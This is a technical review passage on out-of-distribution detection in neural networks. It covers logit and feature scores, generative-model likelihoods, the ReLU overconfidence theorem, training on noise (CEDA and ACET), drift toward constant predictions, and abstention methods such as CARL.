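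A designer couldn't have made that choice without the outside images. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

The clearest failure came from a small network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks). It labelled 95 percent of test images from those classes correctly. When Li and colleagues showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. No score computed from the logits could have fixed this, because the logits depend only on the features.

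Logits can also discard differences that the features still contain. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) points out that a score based on logits can't respond to variation in the features that the output layer ignores. If the output layer uses only the first of two features, even an extreme value of the second won't change the classifier's confidence.

Li and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, in which ordinary images get low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with AUROCs of only about 0.6. By contrast, the classifiers were as confident on the striped images in Textures as on ordinary images, and detection was close to chance. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary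 images also accepted 66.5 percent of outside ones, averaged over 14 networks and the three outside datasets.

### Remedies that use a classifier

Combining feature and logit scores, as Franc and colleagues do with weighted sums, helps only if the two fail on different inputs. Both are wrong, for example, when a dog has the features of a cat. Li and colleagues normalised confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, then added them. The sum helped several networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

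Outlier exposure also trains the network on images from outside the known classes, and teaches it to give every known class the same probability on them. In a test on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. This result fits a 2024 finding, cited in *GEODE* (2026), that detection gets worse as unfamiliar test inputs differ more from the outliers used in training.

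Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on shifted images of the known classes, such as corrupted photographs. Designers usually want a network to label a slightly blurred photo of a cat correctly, so they build and train it to give the same output despite such changes. Li and colleagues point out that this goal conflicts with using that output to detect the changes.

Another remedy is to train several networks, or estimate a distribution over one network's parameters, and treat disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. The total uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, is then the sum of two parts:

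$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

An ensemble's uncertainty combines the average uncertainty of the individual models with how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that more in-distribution training data makes the models agree, although out-of-distribution inputs remain just as possible. They trained a linear layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its parameters. As the training set grew, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

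The objection works well for a simple model like this one. Linear classifiers fitted to different samples also agree at $x = 5$ in the one-dimensional example. But more flexible classifiers can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere, like the two that disagreed at $x = 10$. An ensemble that kept such classifiers could still disagree far from the data.

Adding an "unseen" class gives the network a label for unfamiliar inputs, but the class needs training examples, and it generalises from them by similarity, like any other class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. The network put bottles and cans in the unseen class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

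Larger networks and more training images help, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, 83 percent of out-of-distribution images passed the confidence threshold with ResNet-18, compared with 70 percent with the much larger ConvNeXt V2-L. On Textures, the share fell from 71 to 55 percent. Even with the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. Some of the largest improvements came from networks whose pre-training data included the supposedly unseen classes.

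Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained differently, and averaged the results of 21 detection methods. As accuracy increased, detection first improved and then declined.

### Generative models

A generative model's likelihood $p(x)$ can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs, although it seems a more direct measure of unfamiliarity because the model learns the distribution of the training inputs without using labels. Li and colleagues recount that several papers in 2018 and 2019 found that generative models could assign higher likelihoods to outside images than to images like those they had trained on. One explanation is that the likelihoods depended mainly on how neighbouring pixels relate and very little on what the picture showed.

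Newer models can also fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The training loss of a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet worked reasonably well for detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on Textures. When Li and colleagues added noise to the texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on any.

Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ would not guarantee the best detector, because the best ranking uses the ratio of the outside inputs' density to that of the ordinary inputs. In Li and colleagues' example, ordinary inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, outside inputs come from one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The density ratio grows with $x$, so a detector should reject large numbers, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking by the true density of ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of only 0.86, because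 that density is the same at −2 as at 2. A model that wrongly put the ordinary inputs around −100 would detect the outside ones better, since its likelihood falls steadily as $x$ grows.

A similar conflict appeared in the features of a ResNet-50. Replacing the measured covariance matrix step by step with one that treats every direction alike made the model fit ordinary features worse, but each step improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

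The right density also depends on which differences matter. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that distinguishes breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability it gives each cat breed, so ordinary dogs look suspicious. A cruder model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would be better for detecting other animals.

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found stronger results for generative models on brain recordings. They altered recordings to mimic mistakes a hospital might make, such as using the wrong sampling rate or mixing up the electrodes. They then compared the scores from a classifier that separates normal from abnormal recordings with those from a generative model. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

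| Alteration | Confidence | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |

Reducing the high frequencies smooths a recording, and the generative model gave almost every smoothed recording a higher likelihood than ordinary ones. Typicality corrects for this by flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. SITN (Signal in the Noise) runs the generative process backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the result looks like the random noise the model normally starts from.

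The two kinds of score were useful for different purposes. On unaltered recordings, rejecting those the classifier had low confidence in raised its accuracy from 80.5 to 83.8 percent, while rejecting those that SITN flagged raised it only to 80.8 percent. When half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy without rejection was 67.5 percent. Rejecting by confidence raised it to 69.3 percent, and rejecting by SITN raised it to 80.7 percent. Using both raised it to 84.1 percent, but the system then answered only 43.7 percent of the time.

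These results support Li and colleagues' argument about confidence, and they show that ambiguity and unfamiliarity can differ in a real task. They also suggest that Li and colleagues are too pessimistic about generative models, at least for this kind of shift. But SITN is Bomatter and Gouk's own method, and they tested it on altered signals, not on new classes such as the dogs.

### How much do the benchmark results count?

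A score that measures something other than unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually go together for the inputs a system receives. There is evidence that they often do. In tests of several detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found high AUROCs for many kinds of out-of-distribution input.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend logit scores more directly. They observed that in-distribution images tend to have one high logit and low ones for the other classes, while the logits of out-of-distribution images are closer together. Their score, LogitGap, is the largest logit minus the average of the others. When there are many classes, the average includes only the next few largest logits. They report that LogitGap beats earlier scores on a range of benchmarks.

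That regularity explains why confidence often works, but it doesn't resolve the aeroplane example, where the logits would be just as peaked as a cat's. LogitGap also gives the same score, 3.5, to logits of 5, 2 and 1 as to logits of −95, −98 and −99. The proof that it beats softmax confidence requires dividing the logits by a temperature of more than $2(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, which is 1,998 for ImageNet. The ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1.

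Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents because the supposedly unseen class, memos, had been in the training data. After he retrained the network without memos, the same detector scored 0.911, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. When he held out three other document classes in turn, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.862 and 0.914. A classifier's features can therefore be used to detect new classes that resemble the known ones, even though this failed for the dogs.

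Balachandran also found cases closer to Li and colleagues' description. When the unseen class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, every detector fitted only to ordinary data scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds scored 0.882. The network's responses therefore contained information about the difference that the detectors failed to extract.

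*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) helps to show what an oracle's advantage consists of. Lee and Kang fitted a linear classifier to features in two ways. One version used half of the outside dataset that supplied the test images, and the other used only different outside datasets. They compared both with VarRatio, a score that needs no outside images and divides the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes. They averaged the AUROCs over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

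| Outside images used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset as the test images | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Only from other datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| None (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.808 |

The first row suggests that features often contain nearly everything needed to separate outside images from ordinary ones, so complete overlap, as with the dogs and cats, is probably not the usual problem on these benchmarks. The second row shows that most of the advantage comes from knowing which outside dataset to expect. On CIFAR-100, using the wrong outside datasets gave worse results than using none, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the best directions don't carry over from one dataset to another. No detector could match their oracle without advance information about the outside data, so the gap between the two is a harsh measure of a detector's failure.

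### When detection is possible

Franc and colleagues' impossibility proof and Li and colleagues' objection both leave open what a detector can do when the possible outside inputs are limited. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out which limits make detection learnable. Their detector trains only on ordinary inputs, and detection counts as learnable if enough of these inputs bring the detector's expected error arbitrarily close to the best possible.

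Even if ordinary and outside inputs never coincide, an outside input could lie arbitrarily close to any training example, so the examples give no reliable information about the inputs around them. If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs comes from outside, no detector can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the error of 0.1 from accepting every input.

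Each of the following additional assumptions makes detection learnable.

| Assumption | Inputs the detector accepts | Can one say in advance how many examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of known size separates ordinary from outside inputs | those within that distance of a training example | yes, if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| The density of ordinary inputs changes gradually, within a known limit | those where the estimated density is high enough | yes, under the same condition |
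| The density of outside inputs changes gradually, within a known limit | those very close to a training example | yes, under the same condition |
| Ordinary inputs have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | those in the smallest such region around the training examples | no, with two or more dimensions |

The first assumption describes far OOD inputs and explains why they can be easier to detect than near ones. If the size of the gap is known, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example without ever accepting an outside input. Without a gap, detection depends on how the densities behave near the edge. For example, if the density of ordinary inputs falls gradually to zero, few of them lie near the edge, so the detector can reject that area without rejecting many ordinary inputs.

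When the input is a single number, the last assumption means that ordinary inputs fill an interval. The detector accepts everything between the smallest and largest training examples. With 999 examples, it wrongly rejects 0.2 percent of ordinary inputs on average.

Uniform noise nearly satisfies the gap assumption if the detector works on pixels. There is no strict gap, because uniform noise could in principle produce any photograph, but at CIFAR-10 size a noise image almost never comes within a straight-line distance of 15 from a given photograph. A detector that accepts only images within 15 of a training photograph would therefore reject practically all uniform noise. However, it would also accept a blank gray image, which is typically within 15 of a photograph, and reject any new photograph that has no training photograph within 15.

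This guarantee doesn't extend to a classifier's own scores. They depend on features, and training to separate the known classes does nothing to preserve the gaps between images in pixel space. In Li and colleagues' network, for example, dogs and cats had nearly the same features even though their pictures differ. Noise can likewise be very far from every photograph and still produce the features of a known class, which may partly explain why even far and extreme OOD inputs remained a problem in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

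## How confident neural networks are on noise

Researchers can measure a classifier's confidence on noise directly, but their results have been mixed for about a decade. In *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported that networks gave high-confidence labels to unrecognisable images. They made those images to fool the networks, so the result applies more to adversarial noise than to random noise. In *A baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution examples in neural networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel used low confidence as a sign that an input was out-of-distribution.

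Later papers cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for opposite conclusions. Hein and colleagues list Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper among the reports of high confidence on OOD images, while Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, cite it as evidence that networks are less confident on such images. Both can be right. Suppose mean confidence is 0.95 on ordinary photographs and 0.80 on unfamiliar ones. A confidence of 0.80 is far too high for an image that belongs to no class, but a detector that ranks images by confidence could still do better than chance. Confidence on noise should therefore be compared both with confidence on ordinary inputs and with $1/K$, the confidence of a network that gives all $K$ classes the same probability.

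### The ReLU theorem

A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier built from such units assigns one class a probability close to 1 when the input is far enough from the origin, in almost any direction. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logit of class $k$ is

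$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns of on and off. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, and the logits are linear in each. Every region is convex, which means that the straight line between two of its points never leaves it.

Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $t$ moves it along a ray from the origin, which is the black image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains everything between them, so the ray can't leave a region and return. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

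In that last region, the logit of class $k$ along the ray is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ grows fastest, and its lead over every other class increases in proportion to $t$. Its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-t\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

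With two classes whose logits differ by $0.5t$, the confidence is 0.5 at $t = 0$, 0.73 at $t = 2$ and 0.993 at $t = 10$. With ten classes, where the largest logit exceeds each of the other nine by $0.5t$, the confidence is 0.1 at $t = 0$, 0.23 at $t = 2$, 0.94 at $t = 10$ and 0.9996 at $t = 20$.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the same region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes the few directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

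Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't solve the problem. With a temperature of 1,000, the gap in the two-class example is $0.0005t$, and the confidence still reaches 0.993 at $t = 10{,}000$. A margin threshold doesn't help either, because the distance to the nearest decision boundary also eventually grows in proportion to $t$. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their logits shrink with distance.

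Hein and colleagues add that a reject option won't detect these inputs. This is true of a threshold on confidence, but it seems too strong for a network with a separate "abstain" class, such as CARL. The theorem guarantees that one logit dominates but doesn't specify which, so in some directions it could be the logit for abstaining.

### Noise images within the valid range

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because $t$ must grow without limit and pixel values can't exceed 1. A uniform-noise image at CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 values, the largest of which is typically about 0.9997, so multiplying the image by more than about 1.0003 pushes a pixel value above 1.

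To test how far out the high confidence begins, they scaled uniform-noise images by a factor $t$ and searched for the smallest $t$ at which a network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of four networks. The scaled images usually had values above 1, which is outside the valid range, so they also moved the values back into range and measured confidence again.

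| Training data | Median $t$ for 99.9% confidence | Valid images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

At $t = 8.1$, about 88 percent of the values in a uniform-noise image exceed 1 and are cut off at 1. The result is a valid image, nearly white with scattered specks, that shows no object. The theorem doesn't predict high confidence on it, because cutting off the values moves the image away from the ray. Ordinary networks are still extremely confident on some valid noise images, and searching over brightness alone was enough to find them. Because the brightness was chosen by search, the percentages don't describe unadjusted noise.

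### Measurements on random noise

Hein and colleagues tested networks on smoothed noise, without any search. They made half of the images from uniform noise and half by shuffling the pixels of training images. They then blurred all the images and stretched the contrast so that the values again filled the range from 0 to 1. The next table gives the mean confidence of four ordinarily trained networks and how well a confidence threshold separates the noise from test images. The last column is the share of noise images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95 percent of test images.

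| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | $1/K$ | AUROC | Noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.1 | 0.943 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.1 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.01 | 0.672 | 92.8% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on ordinary images in all four cases, but it stayed far above $1/K$. On MNIST, the difference was large enough to detect noise almost perfectly, even though a mean confidence of 0.463 is high for images without a digit. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident on noise than the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks, but it was the worst at detecting noise because its confidence on ordinary images was also low.

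Less familiar images didn't reliably get lower confidence. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise (a mean of 0.825) than on house numbers (0.800), CIFAR-100 images (0.764) or photographs of classrooms (0.738). The CIFAR-100 network was also more confident on noise than on any other kind of unfamiliar image. The MNIST network's confidence fell roughly as expected, from 0.821 on handwritten letters to 0.654 on clothes and 0.463 on noise.

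Hein and colleagues trained all of these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce confidence, so the networks were not unusually prone to overconfidence. But they were small by later standards, and the results cover only one way of generating noise.

### Training on noise

One remedy is outlier exposure with noise as the outside images, which Hein and colleagues call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). For each training image $x$ with label $y$ and each noise image $z$, training tries to reduce

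$$-\log p_y(x) + \max_k \log p_k(z)$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on the noise image. This logarithm is 0 at full confidence and lowest when every class has a probability of $1/K$. Each training batch is half ordinary images and half noise.

CEDA lowers confidence at the noise images it samples, and confidence may rise again just beside them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore replaces each noise image with the worst one nearby. It starts at $z$ and uses projected gradient descent to look for an image $u$ on which the network is as confident as possible:

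$$\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)$$

Each pixel value may change by up to 0.3, almost a third of its range. In the examples Hein and colleagues show, the altered images still have no structure resembling the training images. The search runs for 40 steps during training and 200 in the test for adversarial noise. The next table gives the mean confidence of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

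| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet classes unlike CIFAR-10's | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

CEDA brought confidence on smoothed noise down to exactly $1/K$ on all four training datasets. This result is less impressive because the test noise was generated in the same way as the training noise, so the network had in effect learned one more category, whose correct answer is equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a small deliberate change to the noise still raised the confidence to 0.985. MNIST was an exception, with a mean confidence on adversarial noise of only 0.102 after CEDA and 0.162 after ACET.

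ACET closed most of the gap on the other datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.87 percent with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44 percent with ACET. On CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, from 31.97 to 32.24 percent. The network can lower its confidence on noise without hurting its accuracy because noise images and photographs hardly overlap.

The ACET network trained on CIFAR-100 has a mean confidence of 0.013 on adversarial noise, but Hein and colleagues note that the search for such noise either reached 100 percent confidence or made no progress. The mean would be 0.013 if about three noise images in a thousand reached full confidence and the rest stayed at 0.01. A search that follows the slope of the confidence can't make progress where the confidence is flat, so a different kind of search might find more failures.

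The gains on noise didn't extend to photographs similar to the training images. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images was about 0.76 with every kind of training. Both datasets contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, and a network can learn to recognise noise without learning anything that helps tell the two datasets apart. The gains extended more to images that differ more from the training data. For a network trained on house numbers, ACET reduced mean confidence from 0.722 to 0.148 on classrooms and from 0.732 to 0.435 on CIFAR-10 images. For one trained on handwritten digits, it reduced mean confidence from 0.492 to 0.101 on gray versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters.

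ACET didn't fully protect against other kinds of noise either. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test on the ACET networks and returned the noise images to the valid range. Confidence was still above 95 percent for 50.2 percent of these images on SVHN, 3.4 percent on CIFAR-10, and none on MNIST or CIFAR-100. Outside the valid range, confidence still rose, as the theorem requires. ACET increased the median $t$ needed for 99.9 percent confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

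### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became less familiar, a network's outputs tended to approach a single constant prediction, which seems to contradict the theorem. This prediction, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the best one the network could make without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 0.1.

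This constant prediction can be a confident one. If 90 percent of the training images belong to one class, a network that drifts to the constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs has a confidence of 0.9. The drift leads to low confidence only if the classes are reasonably balanced.

To measure the drift, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and product reviews by different users. They scored the unfamiliarity of each test set by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The networks' predictions moved closer to the constant one as this score rose, for both images and text, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

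Kang and colleagues attribute the constant prediction to the features of unfamiliar inputs shrinking as they pass through the layers. Training makes each layer respond strongly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary, and the features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions. As these features shrink, the output comes to depend mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the same prediction.

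For example, suppose the biases favour no class and an ordinary input gives logits of 5, 2 and 1, for a confidence of 0.936. If the signal is half as strong, the logits are 2.5, 1 and 0.5 and the confidence is 0.74. At a tenth of the strength, the confidence is 0.41, not far above the 0.33 that results from giving all three classes equal probability.

Kang and colleagues also found two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the features became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the picture. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Noise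 can therefore produce strong features if it resembles something the network uses, even when the whole picture looks little like a face.

### Both results can hold for one network

The theorem is compatible with the drift because it concerns inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction, while the drift appears among inputs of limited size that point in different directions. In their theoretical analysis, Kang and colleagues assume that no input has a length above 1.

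The basic network in their theory has ReLU units and no biases, so doubling the input doubles every logit. Suppose it has two classes, with a logit gap of 5 for a familiar input and 0.01 for a noise input of the same length. Its confidence is then 0.993 on the familiar input and 0.5025 on the noise, consistent with the drift. Multiplying the noise input by 1,000 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence above 0.9999, as the theorem implies. Pixel limits rule out a factor of 1,000, so for real images it matters how strong the features of noise are at ordinary brightness.

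The effect of noise varied a great deal between the networks that Hein and colleagues measured. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 0.949 on test images to 0.825 on smoothed noise. If the nine losing classes tie, its logit gap shrank by only about a quarter, from 5.1 to 3.7. By the same rough measure, the MNIST network's gap shrank by 70 percent, from 6.9 to 2.0. Both networks moved toward a constant prediction, as Kang and colleagues describe, but the CIFAR-10 network remained far from one. Kang and colleagues' own noise tests on CIFAR-10 added noise to photographs of cars, rather than using smoothed noise without an object. They also say that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

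### Using the drift to abstain

Drift can make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs without any such inputs in training. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without looking at the image, the best prediction for any of ten equally common classes is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

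and the best prediction for abstaining is 0. A network that drifts to these constants will choose to abstain. As Kang and colleagues added more noise to photographs of cars, it did so more and more often.

On four datasets, this network earned higher rewards than an ordinary classifier, and its lead grew as the inputs became less familiar. The ordinary classifier was rather easy to beat, because it had no threshold and almost never abstained. For a better comparison, Kang and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to adjust a classifier's probabilities, then had it abstain when its confidence was too low. The reward network came fairly close to this classifier without using that data.

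### Unit tests with several kinds of noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 larger networks, all trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, on 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images, including noise, plain colours and stripes. They call these sets unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10 percent of the images when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images.

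Images can be accepted with confidence well below 1. The threshold for one vision transformer in the paper was 0.38, which is 380 times the confidence of a network that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes.

The next table shows the percentage of noise images accepted when the detector uses confidence. In 0-or-1 noise, each colour value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset of about 21,000 classes. BiT-m, ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

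| Network | Gaussian | 0-or-1 | Shuffled pixels | Shuffled pixels, smoothed | Tests failed, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-m, pretrained | 48.2 | 51.7 | 81.0 | 93.0 | 11 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, pretrained | 0.2 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 52.2 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 1 |
| ViT-B, not pretrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 5.5 | 7 |
| ViT-B, pretrained | at most 4.2 | at most 4.2 | at most 4.2 | at most 4.2 | 0 |

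How often a network rejects noise depends as much on the kind of noise as on the network. EfficientNetV2-M rejects almost all Gaussian noise but accepts half of the shuffled photographs that have been smoothed, so testing it only on Gaussian noise would overstate how well it rejects noise. This may be because shuffled and smoothed images have more in common with photographs than independent random values do. That doesn't explain every case, since the ViT-B that was not pretrained rejected the smoothed version more often.

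The pretrained ViT-B did best, but neither pretraining nor the transformer design guarantees a good result. The same design without pretraining failed seven tests, and the pretrained BiT-m failed eleven. DeiT-3, another vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accepted 72.8 percent of the images in its worst test.

Confidence and distance in feature space each sometimes detect noise that the other misses. For BiT-m, the Mahalanobis distance rejected every image in all 17 tests, so the network's features separated noise from photographs even though its confidence didn't. For the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, confidence rejected every black, white and gray image, but the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them, along with 42.5 percent of the 0-or-1 noise. The Mahalanobis distance failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

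Bitterwolf and colleagues published these figures in 2023, and the networks they tested are older. The results vary so much between networks of similar design and accuracy that they are a poor guide to how a newer vision transformer would do on noise.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and generates a text answer. It has no fixed list of classes to compute a confidence over, so researchers examine its answers or prompt it to state a confidence.

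*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, were given Gaussian noise as the image and asked questions whose correct answer was "no". They answered "no" 69 and 72 percent of the time on one type of question, but only 10 to 16 percent of the time on the other two types. The models gave almost no attention to the image while generating their answers, which suggests that the wording of the question determined most of them. A wrong answer may therefore be weak evidence of how noise affects the model's processing of images.

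*To See or To Please* (2026) tests how much a model relies on the image by comparing its responses to the original picture with its responses to a black image, Gaussian noise and an unrelated picture. If the response barely changes when noise replaces the picture, the model is relying on the question.

Stated confidence can be equally insensitive to the image. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports that GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, correctly identified a tag on an ear and stated 95 percent confidence. With some noise added to the photograph, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95 percent confidence. This is only one example, and it uses a recognisable photograph. The stated percentage also can't be compared directly with the mean confidence of 0.825 that Hein and colleagues measured on smoothed noise, because their figure is a softmax probability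 and this one is text the model wrote in its answer.

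## What abstaining on noise does and does not show

Laidlaw and Feizi knew of Hein and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks are often highly confident on noise, and they report that CARL largely fixes this problem. They suggest three reasons why CARL made fewer errors than the margin rule: the margin rule uses a single threshold for all inputs, CARL can learn simpler boundaries, and some inputs call for abstention for reasons other than closeness to a boundary, such as being far from the training distribution. Their evidence for the third reason is that CARL usually abstains on pure noise.

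Rejecting noise can't by itself explain CARL's lower errors, because Laidlaw and Feizi measured those errors on real images and slightly perturbed ones. It would matter only if whatever makes CARL reject noise also makes it reject perturbed photographs. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is also small. One CARL network had a natural error of 35.6 percent and an adversarial error of 28.2 percent, compared with 37.1 and 29.2 percent for the margin rule at 4/255. (The true advantage may be somewhat larger, since CARL faced six attacks and the margin rule only one.)

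The noise results could still show that CARL abstains for a second reason. That depends on what CARL learns in training and how close the noise images are to a decision boundary.

### How CARL learns to abstain

A CARL network has one output for each class and one for "abstain". For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the training procedure searches within the attack radius for a perturbed image $x'$ on which a wrong class beats both the true class and "abstain". It then adjusts the network to reduce

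$$-\log p_y(x) + w\,\ell(x') + 0.02\,\lVert G \rVert_1$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original image, so it penalizes abstaining there. The second term, whose weight $w$ the designer chooses, penalizes the network if neither the true class nor "abstain" is likely on the perturbed image. In the third term, $G$ is the rate at which the difference between the true class's score and the highest other class's score changes with each pixel. Keeping this rate low makes it harder for a small perturbation to change the label.

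Laidlaw and Feizi tried two versions of $\ell$. With $p_a$ as the probability of "abstain", they are

$$\ell_1 = -\log(p_y + p_a), \qquad \ell_2 = (-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$$

| Probability of true class | Probability of "abstain" | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 8.97 |

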